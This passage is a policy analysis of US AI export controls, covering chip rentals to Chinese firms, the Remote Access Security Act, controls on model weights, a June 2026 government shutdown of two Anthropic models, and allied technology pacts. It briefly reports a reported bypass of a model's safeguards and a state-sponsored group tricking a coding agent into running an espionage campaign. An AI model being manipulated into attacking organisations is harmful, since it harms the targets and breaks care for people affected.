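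These governments have limited room to resist. Malaysia had already tightened its own rules in July 2025 by requiring 30 days' notice before anyone ships American AI chips out of the country, but this does not address renting, since rented chips stay where they are. A government could refuse to police Chinese tenants and invite Huawei to supply its data centres, but Huawei does not yet make enough chips to meet demand in China. The rule also makes refusal riskier. Besides penalties for the country itself, BIS says it may put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

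### The first weeks

Some Chinese companies anticipated the rule. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a 12 November account, based on three unnamed sources, that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing capacity overseas and others had approached data centres about reserving it.

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. A reservation alone may not qualify for this grace period. An application still pending at the deadline is apparently not enough, and operators that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions". Chips that were already in transit when the rule took effect must arrive by 21 December.

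Suppliers acted before February. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, relays a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told the companies that build its AI servers to stop deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told buyers there that the servers they had already ordered would not come. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused lending for such projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure would be more informative if it separated delays from cancellations, because a delayed contract can resume once BIS grants a licence.

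Rental prices also fell. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, quotes the head of Liquid Compute as saying that Asian data centres with spare capacity were "trying to broker it into the US". One would expect this if Chinese demand had suddenly disappeared. The computing power still exists, however, and other customers can now rent it for less.

Some companies are going further than the rule requires. According to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia chip sellers have told neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, that they will not supply them if any capacity goes to Chinese firms. The rule would allow up to 758 H100s. But sellers depend on the neoclouds to count the chips honestly and have little reason to risk a penalty over a few hundred of them, so the limit in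 practice may be zero for some time.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A more direct approach before Congress is the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could require a licence for remote access itself. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was not among the three export control bills that The Business Times reported were in the December defence package.

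The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US export jurisdiction that is physically located elsewhere, if the Commerce Secretary finds the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This is much broader than the November rule. It has no minimum amount of computing power, it could cover software and other equipment as well as chips, and "foreign person" includes Canadian companies as well as Chinese ones. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which kinds of access need a licence. Latham & Watkins note that a Senate version gives examples, including training models that can help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

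The bill would also cover chips inside the United States. Under the November rule, a Chinese company can no longer freely rent 1,000 H100s in Johor, but it can rent them in Texas, because the chips are never exported. As Nanos and colleagues point out, a Chinese company can even build its own data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Treating the two places differently makes some sense, because American officials can inspect a site in Texas and order it to cut a customer off. But the customer can send a trained model abroad in an afternoon, and cutting off access afterwards does not recover the model.

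Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version of the bill, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign companies train models by remote access. If he was right, it is unclear how BIS could impose that requirement by rule ten months after the House vote without a new law.

BIS's best argument is that it has controlled how foreign buyers use American goods, as ECRA allows, including their use to supply computing power to a Chinese company, and has not licensed access itself. This argument is strong for new shipments, because BIS can require a licence for the export and the seller can refuse to ship. A bill that would give BIS clearer powers does not prove that it previously had none.

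The argument is weaker for chips already in place. A Malaysian operator that bought its chips lawfully in 2024, and has rented them to the same Chinese customer ever since, is not exporting anything or changing what it does. That may be why BIS threatens in the rule to restrict future exports to such operators, since it can refuse to let them buy more chips whether or not it can forbid the rental. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have reason to complain.

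The drafting was also unusual, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A court may never examine any of this, since ECRA exempts BIS from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal regulations, and a company that needs more Nvidia chips has little to gain by suing the agency that licenses them. If the Act passed, BIS could regulate chip rentals directly instead of relying on its control over chip sales, but cloud companies would have to know much more about every foreign customer.

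## Controls on AI models and their weights

A company that rents chips to train a model ends up with a file of weights. Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's model of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each they would fit on a single hard drive, and chip controls cannot stop anyone from copying that file. A government that wants to restrict the model itself can aim at three things:

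| Object of control | What a foreign user receives | Can the developer take it back? | US position in early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy that runs on any suitable computers | No | On the control list, but not enforced |
| The model as "technology" | Know-how for making or using a controlled item | No | Never applied to an AI model |
| Access to the running model | Answers to prompts | Yes, future answers | Generally not an export |

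Most people access advanced models remotely, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the servers return the answers.

### The control on weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created ECCN 4E091 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s averaging 40% of their full 16-bit speed would need about a month to perform that many. Based on the chip hours DeepSeek reported, its V3 model used at most a fifth of the limit.

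BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone may download. For closed models, Faegre Drinker notes that BIS added a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extended the control to some weights produced abroad. BIS also warned American cloud companies about US subsidiaries of foreign firms that train an advanced model in the United States and then receive the weights.

BIS never enforced the entry, and Morrison Foerster lists it among the provisions that the November 2026 rule removed. Enforcing it would not have affected ordinary users, because they never receive the weights.

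### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity through a programme called Project Glasswing. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

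Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, says Lutnick backed the licence requirement for foreign persons with a threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

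A "foreign person" in these regulations is an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered a British government agency, a Canadian employee of an American customer, and Anthropic's engineers on work visas. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that a control on foreign staff might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

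Indirect use also counted. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools and automated agents that sent requests to the models, because a foreign employee might unknowingly be using the models through them.

Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off that night. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

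Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. The approved partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter granting the exemption did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

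The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also stops more harmless programming requests. It made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
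- It will report significant safeguard failures and patterns of misuse quickly.
- It will dedicate staff and computing power to joint security research.
- It will work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

### Two legal grounds

Lutnick cited a provision of the EAR and Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

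ECRA lets BIS skip public comment on most of its rules, but section 4817 requires its own interagency and public notice process. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process before naming the models as an emerging technology and, if not, on what basis he had bypassed it. The word "interim" gives the department some defence, since an emergency power would be of little use if officials had to consult the public first. Even so, the members had reason to question whether a model released three days earlier had been through the process.

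Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. This concern had some basis, since Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into carrying out an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

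The order's breadth is the main difficulty. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the risk has a factual basis but says that using these grounds to impose a requirement on every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, is unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that BIS normally sends is-informed letters about particular buyers. The department could reply that a Russian agent can open an account in Toronto, so people could get around a ban limited to a few countries. That would justify checks on accounts, but it is a weak reason to cut off the British government.

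### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both provisions require an export of something the EAR cover. Giving the weights to a foreign engineer probably counts as one, because the engineer receives the technology itself. The department needed a broader theory to cover people who do not receive the weights.

One possibility is that the model is itself "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown objects that Lutnick's letter did not name any such item. (The regulatory definition does contain the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before anyone had this kind in mind.)

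Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might qualify instead, for example if they explained how to build controlled hacking software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the order covered the models as a whole, not dangerous answers, and that answers nobody has yet requested provide at most "potential access" to technology. BIS said in 2016 that potential access does not count as a release.

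The main argument against the order, made in the same essay, is that a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and a user who sends a prompt sees neither the weights nor the model's design. BIS took the same view in its earlier opinions on cloud computing. Tech Policy Press adds that export law is hard to apply in practice to a model on an API, because the law deals with separate transfers of an identifiable item and the model is a continuous service.

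Distillation is the government's best argument that access to a model could amount to a slow transfer of the technology. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, and Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. *Harvard Law Review* compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports.

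The comparison is imperfect because a rival can benefit from distillation without recovering the original weights. But distillation takes an enormous number of queries, so the risk of it is a better reason to limit query volume or suspicious accounts than to bar a lawyer in Canada from asking a single question.

Sanctions law offered another route, since the Treasury already uses emergency powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the statute that grants those powers bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

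On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. The company had built its platform on Fable 5. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded every statute he might rely on. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had considered that doctrine in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs.

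Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether access is an export. Under the regulations' current wording, Legion had the better argument for ordinary users, but the government can make the same claim again.

### How serious the bypass was

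David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's account. He said a trusted partner had shown that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He described the result as enabling "the operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export control as a last resort. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends stopping the possible export before settling the technical facts.

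Anthropic answered that the technique exposed only routine defensive work and none of Mythos 5's special abilities. It tested several less capable models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. If so, Chinese intelligence could still get from a Chinese company anything the shutdown denied it. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

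Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this conclusion, but it published its comparison, while Lutnick's letter gave no technical details. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

The government was right that the safeguards protect a valuable capability. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result on any of them, while the best closed models, with their safeguards disabled, achieved it on an average of 20. A bypass that released all of that ability would give a foreign intelligence service a real advantage. Officials had little time to establish whether this bypass released all of it, and Anthropic accepts that no model is likely to be completely resistant to such techniques.

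An export control was still an odd remedy, because a working bypass is as useful to an American criminal as to a Russian spy, and the order covered only foreigners. Dean Ball, a former official in the same administration, noted that it was also inconsistent to bar Britain from America's best models while being willing to sell advanced chips to China.

### What allies lost

The shutdown weakened the cyber defences of allies who had been using the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Britain lost access even though it had helped review Fable 5. When Lutnick restored Mythos 5 on 26 June, the approved organisations were American, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access for its foreign partners. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might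 be switched off overnight.

Foreign users lost access to Anthropic's newest models, but the harm was limited because Opus 4.8 kept working. American customers lost the same models on the same evening, which probably helped end the episode quickly.

That protection may not last. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute so it could collect information on citizenship. If developers learn to sort users by nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners. Such an order would do less damage at home and be easier for Washington to keep in place.

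### Could allies build their own?

Woodward and Rogoyski argued in August 2026 that governments should treat access to frontier AI as part of national defence, but that few could replace it if they lost it. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. The cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs between $3 billion and $5 billion.

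A country can match an older model for much less than the original cost to train. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost roughly $125 million two years later, before any savings from better chips. The cost of a leading model would rise to between $6 billion and $12 billion over the same two years, at the growth rates above. A middle-sized country could therefore afford to stay two years behind but not to catch up. This calculation leaves out the expertise of the leading laboratories, which is hard to buy.

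National programmes still rely on American suppliers. About 70% of the projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Even five would have fewer chips in total than Colossus 2, an American data centre with some 550,000.

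Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend smaller goals. A government can run open-weight or licensed models in its own data centres for sensitive work, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and a team to test models costs tens of millions a year.

The most convincing part of the case for governments holding model weights is that they can keep using them whatever happens in Washington or Beijing. Much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and deciding which flaws to repair first, does not need the newest model. If a government's data centre runs on American chips, a new restriction would limit the centre's growth but would not shut it down.

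The fallback is weaker against a capable attacker. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole intrusion in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Defenders who test their systems with Kimi K3 may therefore miss weaknesses that an attacker with a better model would find. In July, the US government was also considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and the Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing them. Woodward and Rogoyski sensibly advise governments to keep copies of the weights instead of relying on a download site.

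Their proposal for negotiated access guarantees has the same weakness that they think led Europe to build Galileo, which is that such assurances are "never fully credible". A guarantee might still be worth having if it included a notice period, since Lutnick gave Anthropic's customers no time to move their work elsewhere.

They also go too far in saying that governments have shown the "legal power" to decide who may use these models. The June episode showed that a company will obey a letter before any court has tested it. The distinction matters little to an ally that has just lost access, but a ruling against the government would make another such order harder to issue.

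### What applies to the next release

No American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review process. Developers may give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days, mainly so that it can check for dangerous cyber capabilities. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or permit. In summer 2026, the law firm HSF Kramer wrote that officials had not yet published the procedures or the standards for deciding which models the process covers.

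Officials were already using informal pressure. For example, they reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such a process can be when a developer that declines may face an export control. Taking part does not guarantee protection either. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before its release and still received the letter.

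Closed weights have had no entry of their own since ECCN 4E091 was removed in November. If they are subject to the EAR at all, they presumably now fall into the catch-all category EAR99 unless another entry fits, so whether they need a licence depends mostly on who receives them and for what purpose. BIS can also still send another is-informed letter.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish technical limits in a temporary category, ECCN 0Y521, so that every developer can see what concerns the government. This would be fairer than singling out one company, but a published limit works best for something a developer can measure in advance, such as the number of training operations, whereas the June dispute was about how well safeguards worked after release. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale that would score a safeguard bypass on how much ability it adds beyond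 existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency to conduct a 30-day review before release and a 72-hour emergency review for urgent threats. CAISI would form the agency's technical core. It has done more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five leading developers, but it has only about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. Under Rasser's plan, a narrow bypass could be handled with a repair and closer monitoring, and temporary bans would be reserved for acute threats. If Anthropic's description of the Fable 5 bypass is accurate, the new filter would have been enough, and the model could have stayed online while engineers built it.

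## Agreements among allies to share and protect technology

British officials helped test Fable 5 before its release, but this gave Britain no right to keep using the model when the US government intervened in June 2026. Three arrangements offer partners access on more settled terms: AUKUS, a defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States; Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI; and the American AI Exports Program, which promotes American AI products to foreign buyers.

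| Arrangement | What partners get | What they owe | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS exemption | Much US military technology without a licence, for approved organisations | Export laws comparable to American ones, and vetting of recipients | All three governments, through criminal law and control of the approved list |
| Pax Silica | Working groups and possible investment | Stated intentions to cooperate | Nobody |
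| American AI Exports Program | Offers of American AI packages, possibly with US financing | The price of the package | The US Commerce Department, against the sellers |

### AUKUS

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. It is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second strand, Pillar II, covers joint work on AI, quantum technology, undersea drones and hypersonic weapons. One project, announced in December 2023, uses shared AI software to help the crews of P-8A patrol aircraft interpret data from sonar buoys.

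Much of this work falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for military goods, rather than the EAR. An American engineer who wanted to email a drawing of a sonar part to a partner company in Adelaide normally needed the department's permission first, which could take months.

In December 2023 Congress ordered an exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom, on condition that their export controls were comparable to American ones. The State Department certified this in August 2024, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. The engineer can now send the drawing without a licence if it meets these tests:

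- The American company is registered with the State Department.
- The company in Adelaide is an authorised user.
- The drawing stays within the three countries.
- The part is not on the Excluded Technology List.

To become an authorised user, an organisation applies to its own government, which vets it and passes its name to the State Department. American exporters can then look it up in the department's online system. The Excluded Technology List keeps the most sensitive items, including many missile technologies, under ordinary licensing. This limits the exemption's value for Pillar II, since Pillar II includes work on hypersonic weapons.

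Australia changed its law to qualify for the American licence exemption under AUKUS. Since March 2025, after a six-month transition, it has been an offence to give controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia without a permit, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The offence is similar to the American deemed export rule. Universities feared it would disrupt their work with foreign researchers, and the final scheme exempts fundamental research and citizens of 25 friendly countries. Britain relied mainly on existing law, including its National Security Act 2023, and issued a general licence for trade with Australia and the United States.

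The Australian government forecast that the exemption would cover more than 70% of American exports to Australia that fall under ITAR. It also expected its own reforms to remove the need for about 900 Australian permits a year, for trade worth A$5 billion. Both figures are estimates of the trade that could benefit. Actual use is harder to measure because exporters do not have to apply to use the exemption, and records of transfers, such as an emailed drawing, stay in their own files. Some companies will also have kept using older licences that had not yet expired.

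The United States can enforce these duties. If the Adelaide company forwards the drawing to Japan without American permission, it breaks US law and can lose its status as an authorised user. Australia and Britain have less protection if the US government changes its mind, although officials cannot drop an exemption ordered by Congress as easily as BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

AUKUS does little to ease access to AI chips or commercial models, which fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of its remaining licence requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom in April 2024, yet the Commerce Department's letter on Anthropic's models covered British and Australian users in the same way as other foreign users.

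### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The same week, Singapore's digital ministry described the text as non-binding (MDDI, 2025).

The *Pax Silica Declaration* makes no firm promise to share technology. It uses verbs such as "encourage", "seek" and "intend" to describe cooperation on areas ranging from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. It says only that signatories "will endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the technologies of the AI economy. It does not define a trusted partner, specify how much access partners will get or set out a procedure for a partner that loses access. On export controls, the signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", so each keeps its own law.

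The December declaration may exist in more than one version. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces it with a paragraph about President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy. A copy on a Lithuanian government website lacks that paragraph, a difference that would matter much more in a treaty.

Joining Pax Silica requires little of a government, which probably helps explain how fast the group grew. India signed in February 2026 and the European Commission signed for the EU in June. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. A separate statement on AI opportunity, about wider access to AI and better digital infrastructure, had 35 signatories, so a government can support the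 spread of AI without joining the supply-chain agenda.

Members want different things from Pax Silica. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents signing as contributing to the EU's "tech sovereignty", shortly after the Commission had proposed new support for European chipmaking. Bean, who favours the initiative, thinks Washington wants to steer partners away from a "digital sovereignty trap" in AI. The declaration is loose enough to accommodate both aims, but members could not satisfy both if they had to decide jointly whose chips to buy.

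The seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to protect two kinds of assets. One is sensitive technology, including materials, know-how and manufacturing capability, whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems.

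The signatories also proposed five working groups, on these subjects:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI across the economy
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and secure supply-chain hubs
- AI security and resilience

The State Department says the document gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". The baseline would be more useful if it covered the Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, but neither was among the first signatories. The document calls for stronger enforcement of national policies but again leaves the policies themselves to each government. It does not name China, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026).

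Singapore's signature gave it little protection from export controls. The November 2026 rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, took effect four days after the San Francisco signing. The Bureau of Industry and Security put Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, in the same group as Indonesia, which according to Bean had not joined. Membership had evidently not settled the bureau's doubts about diversion, and Singapore had no forum in which to contest the decision.

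Funding has been slow. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or officials had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, and gave applicants eight days to apply. The system would use cryptographic records and AI risk assessments to let trusted shipments through customs faster. It could also help catch smuggled chips, so it may matter more for export controls than either declaration.

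The largest physical project is a planned industrial hub in the Philippines, about the size of 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports mass protests there against the plan and the alliance behind it. Bean thought that the site's company partnerships still needed to be finalised, and that Pax Silica as a whole had few tangible results.

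### The American AI Exports Program

The exports programme organises companies, whereas Pax Silica brings governments together. President Trump ordered its creation in July 2025 to spread American AI abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from US adversaries. It has officially been called the American SI Exports Program since November 2026.

The programme's basic product is a "full-stack" package of goods and services meant to give a foreign buyer a complete AI system. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), each package must include five layers: hardware, data pipelines and labelling, AI models, security, and applications for particular uses. A hospital group could in principle buy the servers, the model and the software for reading scans from one consortium.

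The law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) sets out who may take part in the program. An American company must lead each consortium. The company that owns the model, or adapts an open-weight one, must be at least 51% American-owned. For hardware, a consortium is presumed to qualify if at least 51% of the value comes from manufacturing in the United States.

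The hardware threshold is hard to meet because the industry makes its best chips in Taiwan and most of its memory in South Korea. If Taiwanese chips and Korean memory account for $55 million of a package's $100 million hardware cost, American content is at most 45%, and the consortium loses the presumption. Officials can make exceptions for foreign companies that serve the US national interest, but only for packages sold in those companies' home countries. A Korean company might get an exception for a package sold in South Korea, but not for the same package sold in Kenya.

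The rules on Chinese technology are stricter:

| Part of the package | Rule for Chinese companies |
|---|---|
| Consortium members, subcontractors and local partners | excluded |
| Hardware | the consortium must describe any Chinese products |
| Data, security and applications | excluded |
| Models | excluded, including open-weight models |

A consortium therefore cannot use Kimi K3, even on American servers and with no payment to Moonshot AI. But these rules apply only to what the consortium sells, so they do not stop a foreign ministry that buys an American package from also running a Chinese model. Simpson Thacher thinks Washington may later press other countries to adopt similar exclusions, possibly as a condition of chip licences.

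The Commerce Department received 78 applications by the 30 June 2026 deadline, three times as many as it had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). On 16 November it designated the first 33 consortia. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) counts 19 lead companies among them, because several lead more than one consortium.

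One package, from the business software company Salesforce, contains the company's cloud system on US infrastructure, data management from Informatica, and AI agents that run on Salesforce's own models and those of others (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American commercial diplomats will offer this and the other packages to foreign governments from a "menu".

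Designation gives a consortium help with marketing, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal loans, but it does not guarantee any sales. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee financing or other benefits either. Faster licence review may be the most valuable benefit, given the reported backlog at BIS. However, officials warned in July of staff shortages at the Commerce Department, and if the same number of people handle the applications, giving priority to 33 consortia will make other exporters wait longer.

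On 30 November the department opened a second route for companies pursuing a particular deal. These companies need to supply only the layers the customer wants. This suits a government that already has data centres and needs only a model, and it should make the offer more attractive than a complete system from one supplier.

The programme may still add little to what companies would have sold anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use it for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would pursue regardless. In December 2025, the Center for a New American Security likewise advised reserving public money for strategically important exports that the market would not deliver. Microsoft and IBM had sold to foreign governments for decades before the programme began, so the number of designated consortia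 does not measure how many sales the programme has added. A better measure would be contracts in countries that were about to choose a Chinese supplier, and the department asks applicants to identify such markets.

### Cooperation or dependence

Bean argues for a loose coalition because no country makes everything that AI needs. Some partners can offer minerals, while others have chip factories or capital. A central declaration with separate bilateral deals lets Washington ask each partner for what it does best. Governments can also sign in months, whereas adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists requires Russia's consent. Supporters hope that cooperation will also change partners' habits. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts that American standards will spread along with American technology.

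Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, also presents it as protection against coercion. Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) reports the speech in which he welcomed India. Countries that rely on Chinese minerals do face this danger. A second supplier reduces it, and countries can build one without a treaty.

Critics reply that partners would exchange one dependence for another. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes that phrases such as "Pax Romana" refer to peace under a dominant power. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle". China has an interest in the matter, but some partners also have doubts. An article listed on Just Security's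 *export controls* page argues that Washington's shift away from a rules-based export system is leading India to hedge against heavy reliance on American technology.

The criticism fits the exports programme better than Pax Silica. Countries that want the best AI chips already depend on Nvidia, and signing the Pax Silica declaration hardly changes that. But a ministry that gets its data systems, model, security and applications from one consortium will find it expensive to leave, and has no assurance that a future letter from Washington will exempt its model. Omaar (2025), in *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, recommended including allies as partners, but the programme's content and ownership rules mostly leave them as customers.

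The lack of a treaty is a weaker objection to Pax Silica. CoCom had no treaty either, yet its members used common lists and vetoes to restrain Western sales for more than four decades. Pax Silica could work the same way if its working groups, which so far have only subjects, produced a list and a procedure.

### Terms that would bind

A condition has some force if it names a duty, someone can check whether the partner has met it, and the partner loses something by failing. Washington's agreement with Qatar comes close to meeting all three tests. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, two-thirds for American operators in Qatar and the rest for QAI, the national AI company (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS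 will monitor compliance. Since the chips need licences, BIS can hold back later shipments if the operators break the terms.

The American side of that bargain is less firm. "Up to" sets only a maximum, so the department could approve far fewer chips, and the announcement doesn't specify a chip model. If all 300,000 were B300s, they would have the computing power of about 1.06 million H100s, but Qatar cannot rely on getting that much.

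The vague terms in these arrangements could be turned into duties for both sides. Most of the versions below have a precedent in a system that already exists:

| Present term | A version with force |
|---|---|
| Members "endeavor" to give trusted partners access | The supplier approves a stated amount of computing power by a stated date, if the partner passes a security audit |
| Members cooperate to enforce their own policies | A member consults any partner that has refused an identical sale before approving it, as EU states must |
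| Recipients should be trustworthy | Each government vets recipients and can remove them from a shared list, as under AUKUS |
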